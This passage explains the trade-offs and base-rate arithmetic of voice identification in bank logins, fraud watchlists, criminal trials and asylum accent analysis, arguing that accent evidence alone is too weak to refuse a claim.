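| Use | What the speaker wants | Cost of missing a true match | Cost of finding a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
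| Bank login | The customer wants the system to recognise them | The customer has to prove their identity another way | A thief gets into the account |
| Fraud watchlist | A listed fraudster wants to go unnoticed | The fraud continues | The bank treats an honest caller as a suspect |
| Criminal trial | A guilty suspect wants to go unrecognised | A guilty person may go free | The evidence points to an innocent person |
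| Asylum claim | The applicant wants the authorities to believe them | The authorities may send a refugee back to danger | The authorities accept a false claim |

A bank customer has no reason to fake an accent when logging in. The customer may have a cold or be calling from a noisy street, but a rejected customer usually only has to answer a few security questions. An impostor getting in is a more serious threat, and a cloned voice is much more useful for that than a disguise. The bank can therefore set a fairly strict threshold, provided customers have another way to prove who they are.

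A watchlist system compares callers with recordings of known fraudsters, who have good reason to disguise their voices. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them from people on the list. The system correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other callers, which is 999 honest people. About one flag in 12 is correct. If disguise then hides two in five of the 90 fraudsters, the same proportion of false rejections as in the American experiment, the system catches only 54 but still flags 999 honest people, so about one flag in 20 is correct.

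The right threshold depends on what the bank does after flagging a caller. In this example, there are 999 honest callers for each listed fraudster. If missing a fraudster is 100 times as bad as asking an honest caller a few extra questions, the bank should flag a caller when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 10. If the bank blocks the account instead, and this makes a false match ten times as bad, the threshold should be about 100. Disguise makes the choice harder, because a lower threshold catches more disguised fraudsters but also flags more honest customers.

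A fraudster may face both systems in one call, claiming to be a customer while hoping to avoid a watchlist match. A crude disguise might prevent the match, but it wouldn't make the fraudster sound like the customer. A good clone of the customer's voice could do both, so both checks may fail at once if the bank relies on voice for each.

Asylum authorities may instead need to know whether an applicant grew up speaking with a certain accent or is feigning it to claim a particular origin. Speaker verification software can't determine this, because it compares individuals, not places of origin. The authorities need somebody who knows the accent well, like the Syrian listeners in the tests on Syrian speech.

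Even 90% accuracy could do great harm if most applicants are honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are feigning an accent and the analyst judges 90% of each group correctly. The analyst doubts 45 of the 50, but also doubts 95 of the 950 honest applicants. About two-thirds of the people under suspicion are telling the truth.

A genuine applicant may also no longer sound typical of their home region. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites studies in which moving to a new area changed people's vowels over many years, and learning a second language changed how people spoke their first. Refugees may have done both before anyone records them. An unexpected vowel can therefore be a reason to ask where an applicant has lived, but it is too weak on its own to justify refusing a claim.
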